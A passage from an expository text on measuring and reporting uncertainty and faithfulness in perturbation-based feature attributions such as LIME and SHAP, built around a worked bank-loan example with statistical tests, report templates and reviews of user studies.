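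The fidelity score, R², is the most relevant measure, but it comes from only 32 perturbations, and Dehghani and colleagues mention no held-out perturbations. The prompt, "What is the meaning of life?", has six words, so a fit to 32 perturbations would give an R² of about 0.19 even if the outputs were pure noise. When Dehghani and colleagues raised the number of perturbations to 256, R² fell from 0.71 to 0.43 for GPT-3.5, from 0.71 to 0.24 for LLaMA 3.1 and from 0.72 to 0.27 for Claude 2.1. Adjusted R², which accounts for the number of features, fell almost as sharply, so overfitting explains only a small part of the drop.

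The average squared error fell over the same range, from 0.039 to 0.012 for GPT-3.5. R² and the error can fall together only if the responses varied less in the larger samples. The surrogates for 32 and 256 perturbations were therefore fitted to responses with different spreads, and their R² values aren't directly comparable. R² values for different measures of the distance between responses aren't directly comparable either. Dehghani and colleagues chose the measure with the highest R², but changing the measure also changes the quantity that the surrogate has to predict.

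### The objection from unusual inputs

All these tests alter the input or the model's internal state, and the result may be unlike anything that occurred in training. Examples include a sentence with half its words missing, a photograph with grey patches, and a heavily indebted applicant with a spotless payment record. The model's output may then reflect how it handles unusual inputs rather than how it uses the feature in normal cases. A surrogate fitted to similarly unusual inputs may predict these outputs well and pass the test, even if it misrepresents the model's normal behaviour.

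How serious this is depends on the alteration. A document with one sentence removed usually still reads like a document, but ContextCite's random ablations of a 98-sentence context nearly always keep between 39 and 59 sentences. Its LDS therefore measures faithfulness on contexts missing about half their sentences, and gives almost no direct evidence about the effect of removing a single sentence from the full context. This is the right test for a user who wants to know what the model does with incomplete documents, but an indirect one for a user who wants to know why the model gave its answer to the complete document.

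Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, accept the objection and conclude that the model has to change. They work for Guide Labs, which builds the kind of model they recommend. They call an attribution faithful only if it meets two conditions. *Agreement* means that the predicted effect of an intervention is within a stated tolerance of the observed effect. *Validity* means that the intervention belongs to a family the model was trained to handle. A test that uses zero vectors or random words could meet the first condition but not the second.

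Steerling-8B is a language model trained to fill in gaps. Training replaces a random share of the words, anywhere from none to all, with a mask symbol, and the model has to restore them. Prompts with masked words are therefore ordinary inputs for the model, so masking a word is a fair test of its effect. For changes to internal features, its developers ask that the new values stay within the range the model produces by itself. The model also adds up the contributions of named concepts just before the output, so the effect of changing one of them on the output's score can be predicted exactly.

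This answers the objection for models trained in this way, but the bank can't apply it to an existing model without further training. Validity also does not guarantee agreement. Madsen and colleagues define a word's attribution as the change in the model's output when only that word is masked. If the bank's two-feature model had been trained on masked files and gave the outputs in the earlier table, each feature would have an attribution of 0.8. Together they predict a drop of 1.6 when the bank masks both, but the actual drop is 0.8.

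Masking an input can also test something different from what the reader has in mind. A model trained to fill gaps may infer a masked debt from the rest of the application. Masking then shows what the model does when the debt is unknown, while the applicant wants to know what it would do if there were no debt. For an existing model, the practical course is to test the explanation on changes that could really occur, such as a smaller debt in an otherwise consistent file.

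### The uncertainty of a faithfulness score

A faithfulness score, like the weights it is used to evaluate, is an estimate. It depends on which alterations the analyst drew, so a small test can easily be misleading. Two random orders of five ablations have a rank correlation of at least 0.8 in 8 of the 120 possible arrangements (6.7%). The worked example above is therefore weak evidence that its three weights predict the model's behaviour better than chance. For an LDS of 0.8, an approximate 95% interval runs from 0.62 to 0.90 with 32 test ablations and from 0.74 to 0.85 with 200. This approximation is unreliable when the outputs form clusters, as in the Antarctic example, and bootstrapping the held-out ablations is then safer.

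Model rankings based on R² can be unreliable when no interval is reported, as the gSMILE results show. Dehghani and colleagues give two R² values for Claude 2.1 with 32 perturbations of the same prompt, 0.697 in one table and 0.721 in another. Claude 2.1 has the lowest R² of the three models if the first value is used and the highest if the second is used.

In the study of GPT-2's internal features, the score depends on which features the researchers test. If the 116 features were a random sample, the correlation of 0.256 between SHAP and the size of the effect would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.42. For the direction of the effect, the correlation was −0.054 and the interval would be roughly −0.23 to 0.13, so a weak positive relation remains possible. When Xie and Al-Moubayed tested ten random draws of 20 features each, no correlation remained significant after correction.

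An analyst comparing two methods should test both on the same inputs with the same alterations, and calculate the interval for the difference between their scores. Some inputs are hard for every method, and that variation cancels in the difference.

Finally, an interval for an average score gives little information about any one explanation. The 16 rank correlations for Natural Questions average 0.79 ± 0.09, and 1,000 examples with the same spread would narrow this to about ±0.01. One of the 16 explanations would still have a correlation of 0.37, and the person who received it could not tell that from the average.

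## How to report weights with their uncertainty

If the bank had printed a rank correlation of 0.37 beside the weights, the person who received that explanation would have had reason to be cautious about them. Most of the figures a reader needs take little extra work once the analyst has queried the model, so the bank could add them to its three-line printout.

### What belongs in the report

The report should name the output and its scale. A weight of 0.30 on the probability scale can turn an acceptance into a refusal, but on the log-odds scale it raises a probability of 50% only to 57%.

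The report should next describe the perturbation distribution and the baseline, because they can determine even the sign of a weight, as they did in the XOR filter. It should state how often each feature stays on, what replaces it when it is off, and how the closeness score works. Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the baseline is a failure only if researchers do not report the baseline or present their result as the only correct one.

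A second analyst who knows the number of perturbations and the random seed can reproduce the weights exactly. Reporting the seed doesn't make the weights more precise, though, and an analyst who tries several seeds can report only the one that gives the most convenient ranking. Choosing the seed in advance, or averaging over all the runs, prevents this.

Each weight needs a labelled interval, because "0.30 ± 0.04" could mean a standard deviation between runs, a standard error or a 95% interval. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) includes a conference checklist, under which authors should state which of these their error bars show, how they calculated them and which source of variation they cover. They should also avoid symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values.

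An interval can cover a minor source of variation and omit the main one. Caraker and colleagues ran KernelSHAP 20 times on one small neural network, each time with 50 new baseline records. The order of 11% of feature pairs was unstable across these runs, compared with 87% across 20 retrained networks.

The report also needs a faithfulness score computed on held-out perturbations, with its own interval, and the surrogate's typical error in the units of the model's output. LIME returns the surrogate's prediction for the original input, so the analyst only has to print it next to the model's output. The report should mark features as tied when the data can't distinguish their ranks, since readers will otherwise take the printed order as a finding.

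### Deciding whether two weights differ

Suppose two weights are 0.30 and 0.24, each with a standard error of 0.04. To test whether they differ, the analyst divides their difference by its standard error:

$$z=\frac{w_j-w_k}{\sqrt{s_j^2+s_k^2-2c_{jk}}}$$

Here $s_j$ and $s_k$ are the standard errors, and $c_{jk}$ is the covariance of the two errors. If the errors are independent, $c_{jk}$ is zero, so the denominator is √(0.04² + 0.04²), or 0.057, and $z$ is 0.06/0.057, or about 1.1. This is well below 1.96, the usual threshold for a 5% error rate, so the analyst can't rank either feature above the other. Weights of 0.30 and 0.17 with the same standard errors give a $z$ of about 2.3, which is above the threshold.

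Yet the 95% intervals in the second comparison, 0.22 to 0.38 and 0.09 to 0.25, overlap. Two such intervals separate only when the weights differ by more than 2 × 1.96 × 0.04, or 0.157, while the test requires a difference of only 0.111. The test's threshold is lower because independent errors rarely push both weights towards each other by their full margins at once. Overlapping intervals therefore don't show that two weights are equal, although intervals that don't overlap are enough to establish which weight is larger.

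Readers easily make the mistake of comparing two weights by checking whether their intervals overlap. Slack and colleagues show a BayesLIME explanation of a predicted rearrest in which the intervals for prior offences and sex overlap, and they conclude that neither is clearly more important. That may be true, but only a test of the difference between the two weights can establish it.

The errors of two weights from the same run are often not independent. KernelSHAP's weights must add up to a fixed total, so if one is too high, the others must be too low on balance. Caraker and colleagues show that if the weights of $m$ features have a fixed total and equal variances, each pair has a correlation of −1/(m − 1). (For more than three features, this also requires all the covariances to be equal.)

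| Correlation of the errors | Standard error of the difference | z for 0.30 and 0.24 | z for 0.30 and 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.040 | 1.50 | 3.25 |
| 0 | 0.057 | 1.06 | 2.30 |
| −0.33 (four features, fixed total) | 0.065 | 0.92 | 1.99 |
| −0.5 (three features, fixed total) | 0.069 | 0.87 | 1.88 |

The second comparison passes with four features but fails with three, although the weights and their standard errors haven't changed. With the bootstrap, the analyst doesn't need to work out the covariance. The analyst subtracts one weight from the other in every refit and reports the middle 95% of these differences as the interval.

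Testing many pairs also makes false positives more likely. Four features form six pairs, and if all four had the same true weight, an analyst using a threshold of 1.96 would find at least one pair different about 20% of the time. Dividing the 5% error rate among the six tests raises the threshold to 2.64, and with ten features and 45 pairs it rises to 3.26. The $z$ of 2.30 is below both of these thresholds, so it would be enough only if the analyst had chosen that one comparison before seeing the weights.

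### A worked report

The bank's model gives an application a 0.90 probability of refusal, and the analyst explains it with four features. Each feature keeps its value with probability one half and otherwise takes the value of a randomly drawn past applicant. All perturbations count equally. A first run of 100 gives these weights, each with a standard error of 0.04:

- debt-to-income ratio: 0.30
- missed payments: 0.24
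- recent credit applications: 0.17
- years in current job: −0.07

At the threshold of 2.64, and assuming independent errors, the analyst can say only that debt and missed payments both matter more than the job. The job's weight of −0.07 is only 1.75 standard errors from zero, so even its sign is unclear. The analyst therefore adds 300 perturbations, which halves the standard errors to 0.02. For simplicity, suppose the weights stay the same.

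By size of weight, debt now clearly ranks above recent applications ($z$ = 4.6), and these two and missed payments all rank above the job. But debt still can't be separated from missed payments ($z$ = 2.1), nor missed payments from recent applications ($z$ = 2.5). Ranks like "joint first" don't fit this result, because missed payments is tied with two features that are not tied with each other. A tie also doesn't mean that two weights are equal, because debt's lead over missed payments could be anything from −0.01 to 0.13 after the correction for six comparisons.

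The analyst then runs 200 further perturbations that played no part in the fit and fills in the report.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output explained | Probability of refusal, 0.90 for this application |
| Altered applications | Each feature kept with probability 0.5, otherwise replaced by a random past applicant's value; all weighted equally |
| Queries | 400 for the fit and 200 for the test; seed chosen in advance |
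| Weights with 95% intervals | Debt 0.30 ± 0.04; missed payments 0.24 ± 0.04; recent applications 0.17 ± 0.04; job −0.07 ± 0.04 |
| Variation covered | The random draw of altered applications, but not retraining of the model |
| Test on 200 unused perturbations | R² 0.53 (95% interval 0.43 to 0.62); typical error 0.20 |
| Surrogate's prediction for this application | 0.81 |
| Order | Debt above recent applications; missed payments tied with both; job last |

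The typical error of 0.20 is the most important entry for the applicant. The weights are fairly precise, but they are averages, and the surrogate often misses by a wide margin on a single application. The analyst therefore also queries the model on one realistic change. Lowering the debt ratio from 45% to 30%, with everything else unchanged, brings the probability of refusal down to 0.72. The letter could then read:

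> Your debt-to-income ratio, missed payments and recent credit applications all counted towards refusal. On average, the debt ratio counted for more than the recent applications. We can't say exactly where missed payments rank. Your years in your current job counted slightly in your favour. These findings come from many altered versions of your application, and our summary was often quite inaccurate for a single version. We also tested one change directly. With a debt ratio of 30% instead of 45%, our model would still have refused you, but by a smaller margin.

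The letter leaves out the weights and keeps only the conclusions they support. An auditor would get the table.

### Four cases

The right wording for a weight of 0.30 depends on its precision and faithfulness. In this table, "faithful" means that the surrogate predicts the model's behaviour on single altered applications.

| Case | Evidence | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Precise and faithful | 0.30 ± 0.01; typical error 0.02 | "This debt ratio adds about 0.30 to the probability of refusal, almost regardless of the other features." |
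| Precise but unfaithful | 0.30 ± 0.01; typical error 0.20 | "The debt ratio adds 0.30 on average, but its effect on this application could be very different." |
| Imprecise but faithful | 0.30 ± 0.19; no misfit beyond the noise in the model's answers | "The debt ratio probably adds between 0.11 and 0.49. More queries would narrow this range." |
| Neither | 0.30 ± 0.20 from 25 perturbations; typical error 0.25 | "We could not measure the effect of the debt ratio reliably." |

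The second case is the most likely to mislead, because its interval looks as good as the first's. The third case arises mainly when the model's answers are noisy, for example when it returns only "refuse" or "accept". For a deterministic model, a small misfit usually makes the weights precise as well. With so few noisy answers, the analyst may be unable to tell the third case from the fourth for a single applicant, and may need to test the surrogate on many similar applications first.

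### When to withhold the weights

In the fourth case, the bank should leave the number out, because many readers will remember 0.30 and forget the caveat. It should also leave a weight out if the interval for the held-out R² includes zero, since the surrogate may then predict no better than a constant. The same applies if the weight changes sign between two equally reasonable perturbation distributions, unless the report shows both. If the results of direct queries contradict what the applicant would conclude from a weight, the bank should report those results instead.

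Withholding weights doesn't release a lender from a duty to give reasons, such as the one under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Direct queries can often supply a reason, as in the letter above. The bank should also record how often it withholds weights and on what grounds, because an auditor who saw only the explanations that passed its tests would think the model was easier to explain than it is.

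### The Sarpong and Commey checklist

Sarpong and Commey propose a list of ten items for authors and reviewers of any study that reports attributions. They do not present the list as an agreed standard.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| R1 | The model, its training data and the output explained |
| R2 | What counts as a feature, and any grouping, clipping or smoothing before display |
| R3 | The baseline |
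| R4 | The meaning of an absent feature, or the perturbation distribution |
| R5 | The path from baseline to input, or the strategy for sampling combinations of features |
| R6 | The mathematical properties that the method satisfies and those it does not |
| R7 | The approximation: sample size, seeds, variance estimates and signs of convergence |
| R8 | Sanity checks |
| R9 | At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability |
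| R10 | Known failures that could affect this case |

The sanity checks in R8 replace the model's parameters with random ones or shuffle the training labels. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the model has learnt.

R7 and R9 deal with uncertainty. Under R7, studies should report variance estimates "where feasible", and a study could meet this with one overall figure instead of an interval for each weight. The list doesn't include an interval around the faithfulness score or a statement of which ranks are ties. It also has no separate item for retraining, though a stability measure under R9 could cover it. Sarpong and Commey treat uncertainty from the training process as an open problem and ask whether an attribution should be a distribution rather than a single set of numbers.

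The checklist's worked example, a credit-risk model explained by TreeSHAP, shows how easily a report can leave out uncertainty. Under R7, it reports exact computation with no sampling error, but the baseline consists of 1,000 reference samples, and a different 1,000 would give slightly different weights. Under R9, it gives an infidelity of 0.012 but no measure of stability, although the item calls for one. It also omits the infidelity of an explanation that gives every feature zero weight, so readers can't tell whether 0.012 is good.

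The example handles R10 better. It reports a correlation of 0.71 between income and debt-to-income ratio, and includes a warning that the method understates their joint effect.

If two methods disagree about the same prediction, Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output with the same features. They then recommend comparing the methods' baselines and treatment of absent features, and finally measuring each method's approximation error against a run with more samples. A difference is worth reporting as a disagreement only if it remains after these checks.

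### Disclosing instability under retraining

Caraker and colleagues provide a template for reporting rankings that change when the developer retrains the model. It includes the correlated features, the correlation threshold that groups them, the estimated share of retrained models in which their order reverses, and advice to treat them as interchangeable contributors. It also includes a statement that the order between groups is stable. Across five models for a dataset of German loan applications, the order of the applicant's job type and telephone ownership varied, with a flip rate of 40%. A disclosure based on the template could read: "Job type and telephone ownership are correlated. Their order reverses in about 40% of retrained models, so neither should be ranked above the other."

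In a simulation with five correlated income features, the main reason for refusal depended on which of 25 models produced it for 43.2% of 6,602 refused applicants. The most common switch was between salary and bonus. An applicant might reasonably object to a letter that lists bonus as the main reason if it would have been salary under another model.

The template's statement about stable groups needs care because it relies on DASH's test for ties, which separates two features only if $Z$, their average difference measured in standard errors, is above 1.96. Caraker and colleagues link this threshold to a flip rate of roughly 2.5% or less, but that rate applies to a ranking based on the average of all the models. By their own formula, the chance that a single retrained model reverses the order is about $\Phi(-Z/\sqrt M)$, where $M$ is the number of models and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution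 function. At $Z=1.96$, this is 19% with five models and 35% with 25. A bank that deploys one of 25 models would need a $Z$ of about 9.8 to bring the chance down to 2.5%.

They also suggest reporting one total for a correlated group, such as its share of all attribution. This total is a sum of average absolute SHAP values, so it can overstate the joint effect of features that offset each other. If income adds 0.2 to an applicant's probability of refusal and the debt ratio subtracts 0.2, the absolute values sum to 0.4 but the net contribution is zero.

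Caraker and colleagues connect the disclosure to Article 13 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document known or foreseeable circumstances in which the system could endanger people's health, safety or basic rights. On their reading, unstable rankings are such a circumstance, and a provider that uses any correlated features without disclosing the instability may be failing to comply. They note that no regulatory authority has reviewed this interpretation and that it isn't legal advice.

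Correlation between two features is a reason to test whether their order of importance is unstable, but it doesn't prove that it is. In a dataset of 32,581 Lending Club loans, three pairs of features had correlations between 0.50 and 0.86, but none had an unstable order, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

### What the software provides

The LIME package's documentation lists no standard errors, so the analyst has to calculate them. The analyst also has to calculate the spread in SHAP values between models. Caraker and colleagues' published code calls the SHAP package once for each of 25 models, then calculates the averages and $Z$ values itself.

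Some packages attach an interval to every weight. *Fast Calibrated Explanations* (2024) describes one, Calibrated Explanations, which prints a calibrated prediction with an uncertainty interval, then a list of feature conditions, each with its own weight and interval. These intervals come from a different procedure than repeated LIME runs, so a bank shouldn't present the two together as if they measured the same thing. The report should also name the package version, because defaults can change between releases.

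### Do readers judge better when they see uncertainty?

There is little direct evidence that intervals help readers. In the closest study, *Show or Suppress?*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) drew the uncertainty of each attribution over the usual bars as a violin plot, which is widest where values are most likely. The uncertainty came from noisy measurements of the inputs, not from a limited number of perturbations. Showing it helped participants understand the system, but they took longer and their decisions didn't improve overall. Participants who tolerated uncertainty well made decisions closer to the system's, which is an advantage only if the system is right.

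An alternative called *suppression* worked better. It penalises weights on uncertain inputs and shifts the credit to more certain ones. In an example about wine quality, it cut the weight for alcohol from +2.5 to +1.3. Suppression improved participants' decisions and raised their trust and confidence. It also made the explanation match the model more closely, on average, across noisy versions of the input. But a suppressed weight measures something different from an ordinary one. If a bank's model relied heavily on an unreliable income figure, suppression would understate that reliance, which an auditor would want to see. Wang and colleagues let users switch back to the unsuppressed weights, and a printed report could show both.

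More recent studies examine the uncertainty of predictions or forecasts, so they are only indirectly relevant to weights. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that staff schedulers were less confident in their decisions when they saw the uncertainty of a forecast. Lower confidence could be an improvement if they had been overconfident, but their confidence had no significant relation to how well they did the task.

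In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells after being shown a model's prediction and an uncertainty score. They still agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses (40%). If the responses were independent, the 95% interval would be about 25% to 58%, but they came from only five people, so the uncertainty is greater. Showing the score did not prevent overreliance, though these figures don't show whether the experts would have done worse without it.

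*Show me the evidence* (2026) describes a larger experiment on fact-checking, in which 208 participants saw an AI system's verdict and its percentage of certainty. One group also saw which parts of the evidence most affected that certainty, another saw an explanation of the verdict, and the third saw no explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports results from what appears to be the same experiment. Average confidence was 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale, with no significant difference between the groups. Participants did respond to the system's stated certainty, and were more confident when it was high.

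Explanations can also raise confidence without improving judgement. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants' accuracy went from 49.8% after they saw an AI system's answer to 48.8% after they also saw an explanation, but their confidence rose significantly. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) found no correlation between LIME users' self-confidence and their scores on questions about the model. Experts can be just as vulnerable. Slack and colleagues cite a 2020 study of data scientists by Kaur and co-authors as evidence that people are often too eager to accept inaccurate machine explanations.

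The reason to print intervals is that without them, neither the applicant nor an auditor can tell a finding from an accident of sampling. There isn't yet enough evidence to say that intervals also lead to better decisions. A bank that wants to know whether its wording works should test it, for example by asking readers which of two features mattered more when the correct answer is that it can't be determined.

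### Cost

Estimating weights precisely can take many queries. For images of handwritten digits, Slack and colleagues estimated that 200 to 5,000 queries were needed at the loosest precision and up to 20,000 at tighter ones. The higher numbers may be too expensive if users have to pay for each query.

Reporting uncertainty takes much less work than removing it. Standard errors and bootstrap intervals need no new queries, and holding out a fifth of the perturbations reduces precision only slightly. If only 100 queries are possible, a wide interval is still a good result to report. The checks on retraining take more computation, but they apply to the model as a whole, so a bank can run them once for each new version and reuse the result in every letter.

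Caraker and colleagues try to reduce the amount of training needed with a quick screen that compares how often a single model's trees split on each feature. If the screen flags a pair of features, they train five models, and if those confirm the problem, they train 25. If it flags nothing, they consider one model's SHAP ranking reliable. On the breast cancer data, 94% of the flagged pairs were unstable, but the screen found only 27% of all the unstable pairs, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence of stability. For decisions that affect people, training five models from the start is safer, though so few models can still miss unstable pairs.

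### Too much information

An applicant doesn't need all eight entries of the full table, and the extra time in the study by Wang and colleagues was a drawback. *FINCH* (2025), a tool for visualising how features interact, moved additional information to separate plots and views because it made its plots too cluttered. The bank can likewise give the applicant the letter, the caseworker the weights with their intervals and ties, and the auditor the full table. A shorter version may leave out numbers, but it mustn't rank weights that the full table reports as tied.

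### Narrow intervals and trust in the model

Slack and colleagues warn that readers of their own method's explanations may mistake low sampling uncertainty for confidence in the model. A million perturbations could give debt a weight of 0.300 ± 0.001 even if the model were wrong about half of all borderline applicants. Readers might then trust a bad prediction more because its explanation looked exact. Printing "95% confidence" beside the weight encourages this mistake. A better label is "range expected if we repeated this explanation of the same model", with the model's error rate on past applicants reported separately.

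The intervals also don't protect against a developer who wants to deceive. Slack and co-authors showed earlier how to build a model that discriminates on real data but behaves harmlessly on the artificial inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP generate. The surrogate weights for such a model could be precise and pass a test on held-out perturbations, because those perturbations come from the same artificial distribution. An auditor who suspects this should compare the model's outputs for real applicants who differ in the sensitive feature but are otherwise as similar as possible.
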